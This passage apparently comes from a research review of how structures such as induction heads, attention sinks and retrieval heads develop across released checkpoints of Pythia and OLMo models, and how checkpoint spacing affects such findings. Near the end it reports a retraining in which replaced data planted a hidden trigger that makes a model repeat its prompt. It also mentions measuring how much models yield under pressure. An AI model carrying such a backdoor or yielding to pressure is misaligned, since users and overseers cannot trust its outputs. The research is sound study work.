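Gao and Gao learned more about causes by training small transformers themselves. They studied why models learn a gate, a signal that lets them use the labels in a prompt only when some label repeats. When looking up the label always helped during training, no gate formed in any of six runs. They then made the right label unpredictable whenever no label repeated. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four developed a gate. These models had only 3.4 million parameters and an artificial vocabulary, so the result shows a possible reason why large models develop a gate, but not whether any of them developed it for that reason. Even a complete set of OLMo 2 checkpoints could not have provided this comparison, which needs runs that differ in whether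 looking up a label helps when no label repeats.

### Changes after the first checkpoint

Researchers can still follow how a structure develops after a late first checkpoint. In Olmo 3, the earliest persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction). The similarity rose steadily over pretraining, with the largest changes early on. Vectors from the early checkpoints could still steer the finished chat model. The evil persona also changed, with cruelty for its own sake becoming more common in the text used to derive the vectors. This cruelty also became more common in Apertus, even though its first saved checkpoint was at 210 billion tokens.

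Comparisons of the total amount of change are less reliable. The vectors in Apertus moved less than those in Olmo 3, which Moskvoretskii and colleagues attribute to Apertus's later first checkpoint. If most of the movement happens early, a series of checkpoints that starts late will make any model look more stable than it was. It would be fairer to compare the two models only from 210 billion tokens onwards, and the Olmo 3 sample includes a checkpoint at exactly that count.

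Early checkpoints are of little use for some research questions. Huang and Cai recorded how much each model yields under pressure on each of 240 stories, and tested how well earlier checkpoints predict this pattern in the released model. They first made a prediction from a checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added the checkpoint's own pattern of yielding and measured how much of the remaining error disappeared. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, adding the pattern from the end of pretraining removed 15% of that error, compared with 46% for the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning and 92% for the one after preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. Checkpoints from these last stages are therefore more useful for predicting which questions will make a released model give way, and missing checkpoints from the first billion tokens make no practical difference.

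## Misreadings between neighbouring checkpoints

When a study measures only a fraction of the released checkpoints, two neighbouring points on its plots can have dozens of unmeasured checkpoints between them. Several studies from 2026 draw conclusions that depend on what happens in these gaps. Some of these conclusions are still sound, and measuring more of the public checkpoints would settle many of the others.

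### Induction heads and attention sinks in three models

Xu asked whether induction heads and attention sinks form together. The study covers Pythia 1B, the July 2024 OLMo 1B model and OLMoE, with up to ten checkpoints each. Xu ran each checkpoint on 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each with a random pair of tokens A B in the text and a second A later on. A head's selectivity for a token is the attention it gives that token from the second A, divided by the average attention per token. Xu counted a head as an induction head if its selectivity for B was at least 50, which is roughly a sixth to a fifth of its total attention, and as an attention sink if its selectivity for the first token was at least 30 and higher than for five other kinds of target.

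The table shows the checkpoints between which each model reached two milestones: three induction heads, and sinks in half of all heads. The last column gives the number of released checkpoints between these that the study skipped. For the two Ai2 models, this number is based on the regular checkpoint schedule, assuming no gaps.

| Model and milestone | Not yet reached at | Reached at | Released in between |
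|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, three induction heads | step 512 (1.1B tokens) | step 3,000 (6.3B) | 2 |
| Pythia 1B, half of heads are sinks | step 38,000 (80B) | step 143,000 (300B) | 104 |
| OLMo 1B, three induction heads | step 5,000 (10B) | step 11,000 (23B) | 5 |
| OLMo 1B, half of heads are sinks | step 56,000 (117B) | step 126,000 (264B) | 69 |
| OLMoE, three induction heads | no earlier checkpoint | step 5,000 (21B) | 0 |
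| OLMoE, half of heads are sinks | step 25,000 (105B) | step 100,000 (419B) | 14 |

The figure of 23 billion tokens for OLMo 1B marks when its third induction head appeared. Xu's figures for the first one conflict. One analysis puts it at 10 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 6 billion in Pythia. In another, which tracks how early the final model's induction heads can be found, one is already present at 2 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and 0.5 billion in Pythia. Induction in OLMo 1B may therefore have begun well before 23 billion tokens.

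In Pythia, induction heads and attention sinks seem to emerge at the same time, though Xu warns that this may be an effect of the checkpoint spacing. The model has no sinks at step 512. At step 3,000, 14 of its 128 heads are sinks, and it has at least five induction heads. EleutherAI released two checkpoints between these steps, at 1,000 and 2,000.

To find out which selectivities arise by chance, Xu also scored Pythia's heads against randomly chosen tokens at five checkpoints, including step 1,000. At that step, the highest chance score was 7.3 and the highest real induction score was 125, above the threshold of 50. So Pythia had at least one induction head by 2.1 billion tokens, a third of the token count at which Xu first finds any in the main analysis. If no head had passed the threshold by step 512, the first one formed between steps 512 and 1,000, the same interval in which Howe found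 induction in smaller Pythia models.

The chance analysis gives no figures for sinks, so it can't show whether induction or sinks came first. Counting the sinks at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would take two more runs of a small model. If there are hardly any at step 1,000, induction came first in Pythia too. If there are already many, both appeared between steps 512 and 1,000, and the public checkpoints can't show which came first.

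The same gap affects Xu's claim about a precursor. The participation ratio measures in how many independent directions a head's output varies across the 2,000 sequences. It is

$$\mathrm{PR}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the table of outputs, with one row per sequence. In the head that ends up as Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. The head's selectivity first exceeded 50 at 6.3 billion, which Xu describes as a twelvefold lead. If this is the head that scored 125 at step 1,000, which the paper doesn't say, the same calculation gives a lead of only four. Taking both gaps into account, the true factor could be anything from 2 to 16.

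### Coarse releases and coarse samples

A gap in a study's data can have two causes. In a coarse release, the developer published no checkpoints inside the gap, as with OLMoE before step 5,000. In a coarse sample, the checkpoints exist but the study didn't measure them, as with Pythia between steps 512 and 3,000. The two look identical on a plot, but anyone with a modest computer can fill in a coarse sample of a 1B model, whereas filling in a coarse release usually requires retraining the model.

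If a paper describes the checkpoints it sampled as the published checkpoints, readers can't tell whether a gap between them comes from the release or from the paper's own sampling. Xu does this for the paper's most striking result, the rise of attention sinks in OLMo 1B. The share of heads that were sinks rose from 7.4% at 117 billion tokens to 70.3% at 264 billion, which the paper calls a sharp phase transition between "adjacent published checkpoints".

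The checkpoints at steps 56,000 and 126,000 are almost certainly adjacent only in the sample. Ai2's schedule for this model has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which puts 69 between them. The spacing of the sampled steps also suggests that someone selected them. Steps 5,000, 11,000, 25,000, 56,000 and 126,000 are each about 2.25 times the one before, as they would be if someone had chosen evenly spaced points on a logarithmic scale and rounded them to the nearest thousand. It is unconfirmed that all 69 checkpoints are still in the repository, but listing its revisions would quickly show whether they are.

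Between the two readings, 161 heads became sinks over 70,000 steps. They could have changed suddenly or steadily, at about one head every 435 steps. At 117 billion tokens, the sinks were only in layers 3 to 5 (counting from 0), and at 264 billion they were in every layer from 2 to 15. They may have spread outwards layer by layer, and the skipped checkpoints would show whether they did.

The contrast with the other two models is more robust. Xu describes the rise in Pythia and OLMoE as gradual. In OLMo 1B, the share of sinks rose by an average of 54 percentage points per doubling of the token count across the gap. The average rise per doubling was at most 11 points in any gap in Pythia and 27 in OLMoE. So sinks spread faster in OLMo 1B, at least relative to the amount of training so far. But the slower rises may also consist of small jumps that happened between checkpoints.

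Xu's main conclusion is that induction heads and sinks form in separate events, with sinks forming after ten to twenty times as many tokens. The order is clear for OLMo 1B, which had three induction heads at 23 billion tokens and still had no sinks at 52 billion. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the third induction head formed between 10 and 23 billion tokens and sinks reached half of all heads between 117 and 264 billion. The factor could be anywhere from about 5 to 25.

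For OLMoE the factor is at least 5, with no upper limit because induction heads were already present at the first checkpoint. The factor also compares the start of one process with the middle of another. At that first checkpoint, 3.5% of OLMoE's heads were already sinks, so the released checkpoints can't show which structure began first.

### Turnover among induction heads

Xu also found that the heads responsible for induction change during training. Xu compared the induction heads at the first checkpoint that had any with those in the final model. The overlap (heads in both sets divided by heads in either set) was 0.33 in both Pythia and OLMo 1B, and 0.29 in OLMoE.

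These similar numbers come from different histories. The Pythia and OLMoE figures both fit two of five early heads remaining, with one head added later in Pythia and two in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B, the single early head remained and two more joined it, so no head was replaced, even though the overlap is again a third.

Two checkpoints are enough to show that the set of heads above the threshold changed, so the basic finding holds despite the sparse sampling. In OLMoE, the selectivities of the two strongest early heads fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1. Small fluctuations around the threshold can't explain drops that large.

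It is harder to say how much the membership changed. Pythia's early set comes from step 3,000, at least 2,000 steps after the first head had passed the threshold, and OLMoE's comes from the checkpoint at 21 billion tokens. The comparison misses any heads that formed and faded before those points or between later samples, so the number of heads that served as induction heads at some point is at least as high as Xu's figures suggest, and possibly much higher.

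Short-term fluctuation could have the opposite effect. One of Pythia's strongest early heads ends up close to the threshold of 50, where a small change can move it in or out of the set. Comparing the sets at two neighbouring released checkpoints, such as steps 142,000 and 143,000, would show how many heads enter or leave the set in a thousand steps of late training. Without this baseline, it is unclear how much of the change over a whole run is lasting reorganisation.

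Sparse sampling is a bigger problem for claims that something never changes. Xu reports that heads that become sinks always stay sinks, but a head that stopped being a sink and became one again between two checkpoints would still count as stable. The paper's numbers also seem to include an exception, since OLMo 1B has its first sink at 10 billion tokens but none at 23 or 52 billion.

The overlap figures also have a weakness that more checkpoints wouldn't fix: a head can lose its induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by ablating heads whose pattern had faded. In Pythia, removing three of them lowered accuracy on the repetition task by 10.2 percentage points at step 3,000 but did no harm at the end of training, by which time they had become attention sinks.

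One of the faded heads in OLMoE had instead begun to attend to the earlier copy of the current token, which is a step in finding the token that followed that copy. Removing this head from the final model still lowered its score by 3.1 points, a large loss for a model that solves only 4% to 5% of these sequences. Less of OLMoE's circuit was therefore replaced than the overlap of 0.29 suggests.

### A late rise in retrieval heads

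*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports an apparently abrupt change much later in training, in OLMo 2 7B. Retrieval heads copy needed information from far back in the text. To find them, Bayram hid a sentence with a random five-character passphrase in a long book passage and asked the model for the passphrase. A head counted as a retrieval head if, in more than 10% of trials, it attended to the hidden sentence more than to anything else when the model was about to answer.

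Bayram measured 45 checkpoints from the first training stage, usually 20,000 steps (84 billion tokens) apart. The count stayed at about 100 heads for the first 2,014 billion tokens, then rose to between 300 and 449. Bayram places the onset at step 480,000 and calls it abrupt and "phase-transition-like", but says that this describes a single run and is not a claim of a formal phase transition.

This sample is also coarse. Ai2 released a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, so 19 released checkpoints lie between each pair of neighbouring samples. At least one of those near the onset is available, because He and colleagues used step 488,000 in their own study. If the whole rise took place within one gap, it lasted at most 20,000 steps, or about 2% of this training stage, which is quick compared with the run. But those steps cover 84 billion tokens, more than a quarter of all the text Pythia was trained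 on, so the rise could still have been gradual.

The same sample contains a second sudden change at step 700,000, where the number of retrieval heads fell to 112, although the neighbouring sampled checkpoints had 300 to 400. Bayram treats the dip as a passing disturbance and praises the method for ignoring it. It could be a faulty file, like the one at step 116,000 of Pythia 1B, or a real stage that lasted almost 40,000 steps. Measuring the checkpoints at steps 699,000 and 701,000 would help to decide. If both have about 350 retrieval heads, the file is probably faulty. If both have about 110, the model did return to its earlier state for a while, and the late rise was less permanent than it looks.

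The number of retrieval heads in the finished model is a more basic reason to doubt that the ability to retrieve information forms this late. The finished model has only 81 to 95, about as many as the checkpoints before the rise. Those heads are enough for the task, since the model found the passphrase every time, but never after Bayram disabled 87 of them. The first sampled checkpoint already had around 100, so the heads needed for the task may have formed before 84 billion tokens.

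It is unclear why the count falls again. Possible reasons include the second training stage, the averaging of several final models and differences in how Bayram counted the heads. Testing recall at steps 20,000, 460,000 and 500,000 would show whether the additional heads improved it, which matters more for the paper's conclusion than exactly how fast the count rose.

### A shared order of skills

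*What do Language Models Learn and When?* uses sparsely sampled checkpoints to support a broader claim, that different models acquire skills in much the same order. The study tests 91 small tasks, such as copying a string, naming a country's capital, or translating a word and then reversing it. It counts a task as having emerged at the first sampled checkpoint where accuracy passes a fixed threshold. With an 80% threshold, the rank correlation between two models' orders averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

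The spacing very probably doesn't change the broad order in which capabilities emerge. Copying comes early and multi-step arithmetic late, and moving either by one sampled checkpoint would hardly affect the ranking. The result also held with a threshold of 50%, which gave a mean correlation of 0.86, and with a rule requiring a task to stay above 80% for three checkpoints in a row, which gave 0.79.

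The order among the earliest skills is much less certain, because the data can't show the order of skills a model learned before its first sampled checkpoint, which is probably at 20 to 50 billion tokens. OLMo 2 7B has at least nine released checkpoints before 20 billion tokens. Testing those checkpoints on only the easiest tasks would reveal the order of many of these skills and take little compute.

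The study also ties all tasks that a model never learned, putting them in one group at the end of the ranking. Two models that fail the same tasks therefore agree on a large block of the ranking, which shows that those tasks are hard but not that the models learn skills in the same order. Recalculating the correlation using only tasks that both models learned would remove this effect. Recalculating it without every second checkpoint would show how sensitive it is to spacing.

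The definition of emergence probably affects the result more than either kind of tie does. When the study instead dated each task to the checkpoint at which a model reached half or 80% of its own best score, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5. The study's explanation is that a weak model can reach half of a very low maximum early without being any good at the task. The results therefore suggest that models reach a given level of competence on the tasks in a similar order, but they don't show that models make most of their progress on each task in that order.

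### When outputs lag behind the model

Researchers often date a capability by when the model starts giving the right answer. Even with a checkpoint at every step, that date can be too late, because the answer also depends on the readout, the matrix that scores the possible next tokens, which the model is still learning. He et al. found that early in training, a model's internal state can contain the information for an answer that the readout doesn't yet turn into the right output.

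One of their tests uses phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet", after which "are" is correct and "is" is wrong. They trained a linear probe on the last internal state to tell whether the subject was singular or plural. In Pythia 6.9B, the probe was almost perfect at step 512, while the model's choice between the two verbs was still at chance. Replacing the model's readout with that of any other intermediate checkpoint didn't improve its choices. A probe trained only on which words the prompt contained also stayed near chance, so the words alone don't explain the first probe's accuracy.

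Judging by the model's answers, this ability appears after step 512, although the necessary information was already present. The earlier date isn't necessarily right, because the model may not have been using that information yet. In a second task, where the model must work out which of two people receives a gift, the probe scored 93% before the model had any training, so its early success there is little evidence of learning.

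Predictions on ordinary text give more direct evidence that the readout lags behind the internal states. Decoding Pythia 1B's internal states from step 256 with the readout from step 1,000 gave a loss 1.50 nats lower than decoding them with the readout from step 256. For states from step 512, the improvement was 0.15 nats.

The result of using the final readout is harder to interpret. The final readout raised accuracy on the verb task at step 1,000 from 80% to 92.5%, but rotating it to match the early readout as closely as possible lowered accuracy to 56.6%. The initial improvement therefore depended on how the two matrices happened to be oriented.

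He and colleagues tested whether the readout's learning speed matters by training small models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. The task was to predict which of four classes, ranging from common to rare, the next token would fall into. The gap between probe and output closed by step 2,048 with a quarter of the normal rate, and by step 1,024 with the normal rate or four times that rate. The final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats, so two models can end up almost equally good and still show an ability at different times because one readout learned faster.

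The checkpoint spacing also limits how precisely these runs can show timing. The typical direction in the readout was strongest at step 128 with the slow rate, step 64 with the normal one and step 32 with the fast one. Each shift is one checkpoint, the smallest the schedule could show. Halving the warm-up period left the peak at the same checkpoint, but the peak could still have moved by less than a factor of two, because the checkpoints are at doubling intervals.

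Some gaps between probe accuracy and output accuracy remain at the end of training. For phrases such as "The author that admires the senators", the probe on the finished Pythia 6.9B was right every time, up from 73% before training, but the model chose the correct verb only 75% of the time. A study that required 80% accuracy from the model's output would conclude that this ability never emerged.

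The lag is largest in the period where Pythia's checkpoints are relatively far apart. To find out when the readout changes most, the team modelled each token's row in the matrix as a sum of a few shared directions whose strength and orientation can vary across 32 checkpoints. They then combined six measures of change, including how much the directions rotate and how much their strength shifts, into one score. This score peaked between steps 512 and 1,621 (0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training) in all three Pythia sizes they tested. Random shifts in the timing of the six measures rarely produced a peak this clear (p = 0.005 for the 160M and 1B models and 0.04 for the 6.9B model).

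The edges of this window are approximate. Every candidate window had to start at a checkpoint and end at about 3.2 times that step, so the end at step 1,621 follows from the start at step 512. Only two checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000, fall inside the window. When the team resampled the directions in Pythia 1B, the best window ran from step 1,000 to about 3,200 in 117 of 400 trials. The team used every public checkpoint up to step 9,000, so the coarse spacing comes from the release itself. The evidence supports a reorganisation within roughly the first 3,000 steps, but not a start at exactly 0.4% of training.

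In the team's main analysis of Pythia 1B, 24% of the directions were strong early on and then faded. When the team repeated the analysis with checkpoints only from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%, because the later start left out the checkpoints where those directions were strongest. OLMo 2 7B also has very few fading directions, but its first released checkpoint is step 150, so the low number may be an effect of which checkpoints were released and not a real difference from Pythia.

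Xu and Bayram calculated their induction and retrieval scores from attention patterns, so a slow readout can't delay those scores directly. The shared order of skills is more likely to be affected because it depends on correct answers. In OLMo 2 7B, the readout seems to change most between 38 and 117 billion tokens, although that window could be a chance result. If the window is real, it overlaps the first few checkpoints in the skills study, and some of the earliest dates for this model may be late because the readout was still changing.

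## Training a model again with denser checkpoints

If a developer never saved the checkpoints a study needs, researchers can train the model again and save it more often. Dahiya and Blondin did this with Pythia 160M because the released checkpoints were too far apart to follow an early stage in which the model gets worse at a simple task. Their run went through the same stage in the same order as the original, but at a different measured step, and different attention heads seem to be responsible for it.

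### A stage in which Pythia prefers the wrong name

The task is indirect object identification, the one about Mary and John that Tigges and colleagues also studied. John's name appears twice in the sentence, the second time as the person giving a drink, and the model should continue with "Mary", which appears only once. Dahiya and Blondin checked which of the two names the model scores higher, so random guessing would be right half the time. Pythia's accuracy starts near one half, falls well below it, and later rises until the model gets almost every prompt right. Dahiya and Blondin call the checkpoint with the lowest accuracy the floor, which is step 2,000 for the 160M and 410M models and step 1,000 for the 1B model. At its floor, the 160M model prefers the right name on only 31.7% of prompts.

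The overall loss does not show this. On a fixed sample of text from the Pile, Pythia's training data, the 160M model's loss fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000 and 2.68 at step 10,000.

At this stage, the model's most likely next token is neither name on 98.7% of prompts. It gives "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, so the failure is in how it ranks two unlikely words.

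The measured depth of the dip depends heavily on the prompts. At the bottom of the dip, the 160M model's accuracy was 34.2% on prompts with new names and new sentence templates, but 2.9% on 34 hand-written sentences with varied syntax. The earlier workshop version of the study, *Detection Without Suppression*, reports 41% for the same model during the dip. Two training runs are therefore comparable only if they are tested on the same prompts.

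### Why the model gets worse before it gets better

Dahiya and Blondin attribute the dip to two processes that develop at different times. Some heads copy the repeated name and raise its score. Other heads later learn to lower the score of a name that has already been repeated. Until they do, nothing counteracts the copying.

To test the first half of this explanation, they picked out the heads that seemed harmful at the floor, 21 of 144 in the 160M model. Then, on separate prompts, they replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over prompts in which no name repeats. This removes what the head contributes to the particular prompt without adding a competing name. The right name's score relative to the wrong one's rose by 0.80 in the 160M model, where it had been −0.75 in the main test. It rose by 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model.

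This shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy names. Dahiya and Blondin therefore replaced only the information that these heads read from the first "John" with the information from another name. The heads' support moved to the other name, as expected if they copy whatever name is there.

For the second half, they searched the finished model for the head that contributes most to the right preference, and followed it back through training. In the 160M model, this head gives the second "John" less than 1% of its attention at the floor, 85% at step 3,000 and 93% at the end. They then copied the head's final weights into the floor checkpoint and left everything else as it was:

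| Model | Accuracy at the floor | With the transplanted head | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 31.7% | 68.7% | 35% |
| Pythia 410M | 29.3% | 89.3% | 68% |
| Pythia 1B | 36.3% | 81.0% | 41% |

The gap in the last column is the difference in relative score between the floor and the finished model. Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11% of it. Multiplying the early head's own output by 16 raised the 160M model's accuracy only to 36.3%, so at the floor the head was not yet performing its later function, even weakly.

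The transplant is good evidence that missing suppression keeps the model's accuracy below one half, but it does not explain why copying comes first. To study that, Dahiya and Blondin trained small models on ordinary text mixed with sentences like the one about Mary and John. When these sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy dipped and recovered in all three seeds. At 30% there was no dip. In a simpler setting, where copying a symbol is correct in 90% to 98% of examples and wrong in the rest, all ten models went through a dip. A common rule with rarer exceptions is enough to produce a dip, though whether this is the cause in Pythia remains open. This evidence requires training runs with different data, so denser Pythia checkpoints could not have provided it.

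### What the rerun added

Apart from the small models, all of these results come from checkpoints that EleutherAI had already released. Dahiya and Blondin describe the rerun in its model card, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* (2026). They trained the same architecture for 10,000 steps and saved it every 10 steps up to step 100, every 50 up to step 3,000, and every 200 after that. This produced 104 checkpoints, including step 0, compared with 21 for the official model over the same steps.

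In the rerun, accuracy is lowest at step 2,850, which nominally locates the low point to within about 50 steps. But if accuracy is nearly flat around that point, which checkpoint scores lowest is a matter of chance, because a score from 300 prompts has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points.

Dahiya and Blondin also used the rerun to track copying and suppression with the same measure. The copying heads were reliably harmful at step 1,800, and a group of suppressing heads was reliably helpful only from step 6,000. This agrees with the official checkpoints, where copying is harmful at step 2,000 while the main suppressing head is almost inactive.

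The date for copying is imprecise because the harm could have begun at any time before step 1,800, which appears to be the earliest checkpoint in this analysis. The rerun has 44 earlier checkpoints that could narrow the range. The date for suppression depends on heads that Dahiya and Blondin chose at the last checkpoint of each run. For the rerun, that is step 10,000, only 7% of the way through an official run, so the group leaves out heads that become important later.

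According to the paper, its main findings do not depend on the rerun. The rerun adds one more independent case of the dip and shows its timing in finer detail, though how useful that timing is depends on how closely the new run follows the old one.

### Does the rerun stand in for the original?

The model card compares the rerun's loss on held-out text with that of the official 160M model trained on deduplicated data. The losses differ by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onwards. Because the loss curve flattens over time, the same difference in loss corresponds to more steps later in training, so the smaller difference does not necessarily mean that the two runs match more closely.

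The official losses given above can be used to convert these differences roughly into training steps. The loss fell by 0.59 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the difference of 0.287 at step 1,000 amounts to less than 500 steps. The largest later difference was 0.056 at step 5,000, when the loss was falling by less than 0.1 per thousand steps. That amounts to at least 700 steps if the rerun is behind, and perhaps 2,000 if it is ahead. Part of the difference may be a constant offset between the two seeds instead of one run lagging the other. Even so, a match to within 0.056 doesn't show that the runs reach the same stage at the same step.

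The official model's accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 and the rerun's at step 2,850, which suggests a delay of 850 steps, but the official checkpoints are too far apart to confirm it. The official model scored lower at step 2,000 than at the checkpoints on either side, so if its accuracy has a single low point, that point could be anywhere between steps 1,000 and 3,000. The rerun may therefore have reached its low point up to 1,850 steps later than the original, or up to 150 steps earlier.

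Researchers could learn more without new training by measuring the rerun only at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000, as if it had the official schedule. If its accuracy is lowest at step 3,000, the two runs differ in timing. If it is lowest at step 2,000, the spacing could explain the whole difference. The first outcome seems more likely, because step 3,000 is only 150 steps from the step where the rerun's accuracy was lowest.

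If the difference is real, it could have several causes besides the seed. The rerun used the deduplicated Pile, and the paper doesn't specify whether the official model with its floor at step 2,000 was the deduplicated or the standard version. The card also lists a cosine learning-rate schedule without its length. If the learning rate was set to decay over 10,000 steps instead of Pythia's 143,000, it had already fallen by almost a fifth at step 2,850. A model whose learning rate has almost fully decayed usually has a clearly lower loss than one in mid-run, so the close match in loss is evidence against the shorter schedule, provided the comparison extends to the end of the run.

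The two runs differ most in their components. Dahiya and Blondin list 12 copying heads for the rerun and 21 for the official 160M model, and only two positions appear on both lists. Random selections of 12 and 21 heads from 144 would share 1.75 on average. A rerun from new initial weights therefore doesn't help trace a particular head of the original model.

The copying heads are also less distinctive in the rerun. Replacing them improved the relative score by 0.18, compared with 0.80 in the official model. A separate test compared the copying heads with 200 sets of similar heads. In the official model, the copying heads had an effect of 1.09, and the best of the other sets had an effect of 0.06. In the rerun, the effects were 0.319 and 0.316.

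### What varies between seeds

A single rerun can't show which of these differences are normal. Dahiya and Blondin tested nine PolyPythias runs of the 160M model, which partly show which are. Three runs differ from the original in the order of the data, three in the initial weights, and three in the overall seed, which controls both.

| What differs | Accuracy at the floor in each run |
|---|---|
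| Order of the data | 30.7%, 19.3%, 36.3% |
| Initial weights | 29.0%, 35.7%, 27.3% |
| Overall seed | 30.7%, 14.7%, 25.3% |

All nine runs dip well below one half. Replacing the second "John" in the prompt with a third name improves the relative score in every run, by 0.58 to 1.51. The dip and its dependence on the repeated name thus recur across runs, but the depth of the dip varies by more than a factor of two. Three runs per group are too few to tell whether data order or initial weights matter more.

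The table of results doesn't give the step of each floor, so the question about timing remains open. Even if it did, the steps would be no more precise than the spacing between checkpoints, which is 1,000 steps, as in the original run. Van der Wal and colleagues met this limit when they used a statistical model to sort each run's checkpoints into five states, based on properties of the weights. The 160M runs all left the first state at step 2,000, with a standard deviation of zero, but this only means that they all changed in the same gap between checkpoints.

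Dahiya and Blondin didn't repeat the head replacements on the nine runs either, so it is unknown whether the rerun's 0.18 or the official model's 0.80 is more typical. Both questions could be answered with little compute. The head replacements need only public checkpoints, and a few more dense reruns with other seeds would show how much the floor varies.

How much timing varies between seeds probably depends on what researchers measure. Van der Wal and colleagues averaged benchmark scores and measures of linguistic information over many examples, and found that both developed very similarly across seeds. Baherwani and colleagues recorded when a model first answered a single prompt correctly, and found that this step varied widely between seeds. Some of their smallest models never learned to continue a repeated sequence. The timing of induction heads varied little between seeds in the runs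 that Aoyama and colleagues trained. A single rerun may be enough to show how a development shared by all seeds unfolds, but dating a narrow ability requires several reruns.

A rerun can also go wrong. Of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared, two (seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model) were outliers, with sudden spikes in training loss and worse final scores. These two are best left out of estimates of normal variation between seeds, and a dense rerun with such spikes is a poor substitute for a stable original run.

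### The developer's own rerun of OLMo 2 1B

When Ai2 retrained the beginning of OLMo 2 1B, it had the advantage of starting from the original step 0 with the original training setup. The new run still differs from the original because large training systems don't perform every calculation in the same order each time, and the small rounding differences add up.

The new checkpoints extend to about step 37,000. Both runs have checkpoints at three of the same trained steps, the last of which is step 30,000, so researchers can measure whatever they are studying in both runs at those steps and see how far the results differ. They cannot make this comparison before step 10,000, the period the rerun was meant to cover.

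Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained linear probes on 37 of the extra checkpoints, from step 0 to step 36,000, to study moral language. Each probe had to tell apart two kinds of sentence, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The onset is the first checkpoint where accuracy, averaged over the 16 layers, reaches 70%.

| What the probe distinguishes | Onset | Accuracy from word counts alone |
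|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded and neutral words | step 1,000 | 86% |
| Positive and negative adjectives | step 2,000 | 80% |
| Moral meaning that depends on context | step 5,000 | 63% |
| Correct and incorrect grammar | step 6,000 | 59% |

All four onsets would have fallen in the original release's gap before step 10,000, so its checkpoints could not have shown their order. The study's main experiments took about six hours on a laptop.

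The earliest onset appears at the first checkpoint after step 0, so it could have happened at any time in the first 2.1 billion tokens. The first two probes rise from near chance to their final level within about one gap between checkpoints, and Reblitz-Richardson avoids calling this a true discontinuity. The order of the onsets also needs caution, because it matches the last column exactly and so may reflect how easily the test sentences can be told apart by their words. The onset for contextual meaning is an average over four ways of dividing the data, and in two of them it came at step 7,000, later than the onset for grammar.

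There is better evidence that the model learns contextual meaning early. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on three types of sentence and tested it on a fourth that shared almost none of their key words. The probe's accuracy rose from 55% in the untrained model to 67% at step 2,000 and about 82% by step 9,000, while a classifier based on word counts reached only about 60%.

The first probe's accuracy hardly changes after step 4,000, so most of the 37 checkpoints are redundant for measuring it. Reblitz-Richardson therefore also measured how much random noise the probe tolerates before it fails. This tolerance fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. Most of the decline disappeared when the noise was scaled to the size of each layer's activations, so the raw figures overstate how much change the denser checkpoints revealed late in the rerun.

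Researchers who combine Ai2's two runs in one curve should say where they join. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracks how consistently OLMo 2 1B uses the same components for different examples of a task. This consistency is highest in the first 32 billion tokens, and most of its decline occurs between the checkpoints at 76 and 399 billion. The original run probably has no checkpoint at 32 or 76 billion tokens, but these counts fit steps 15,000 and 36,000 of the rerun. If those checkpoints came from the rerun, the curve switches runs where it drops most. The switch is unlikely to have caused the drop, because both runs started from the same weights, and comparing them at step 30,000 would largely settle the question.

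### Is step 1,000 early enough for induction heads?

The formula of Aoyama and colleagues puts the start of induction in OLMo 2 1B near step 329, well before the rerun's first saved point, but it ignores the learning-rate warm-up. If the 1B model had the same 2,000-step warm-up as the 7B, the rough correction for this gives

$$s=\sqrt{2\times 2000\times 329}\approx 1147$$

This is about 2.4 billion tokens, just after the checkpoint at step 1,000. The rerun might therefore have checkpoints from before and after induction, but the estimate is so uncertain that the chance of this is close to even.

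Measuring prefix matching at steps 1,000 and 2,000 would show whether the rerun covers the period when induction heads form. If they are already present at step 1,000, the rerun starts too late. In that case, a researcher could load Ai2's step 0 checkpoint and retrain only the first 2,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 50 steps.

### How to make a rerun, and what it costs

The aim is a run that differs from the original only in how often it saves.

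1. Start from the developer's own step 0 if it is public, and use the same data in the same order. Both are available for Pythia. This gives the best chance that a head in the new run corresponds to the same head in the old one, though nobody appears to have tested how long such a match lasts.
2. Match the batch size, context length, optimizer settings and numerical precision. Keep the learning-rate schedule at its original length even if the run will stop early. He and colleagues' small models showed that the learning rate of the readout alone can shift when an ability appears.
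3. Train past the end of the stage under study, and far enough to reach several official checkpoints beyond it. Dahiya and Blondin's 10,000 steps are three and a half times the step of their floor.
4. Compare the loss with the original at every shared checkpoint, including those before and during the stage, and convert differences into steps.
5. Measure the behaviour itself at the shared checkpoints, with the same prompts. This is a stricter test than the loss, which fell steadily while Pythia's choice of names got worse.
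6. Repeat the run with other seeds if the result is a date or a list of heads.

A model retrained on slightly different data can follow the original's loss closely and still learn different things. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) retrained OLMo 2 1B for 100,000 steps with 1.8% of the data replaced, and found little effect on the course of training or overall performance. Yet the model learned new things from the replacement data, including a hidden trigger that makes it repeat its prompt.

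The more a new training run departs from the original, the greater the risk that it reproduces only part of the stage. Dahiya and Blondin also trained two smaller models on ordinary web text, for 105,000 and 200,000 steps. Both developed the preference for the wrong name, but neither developed the strong preference for the right name seen in Pythia.

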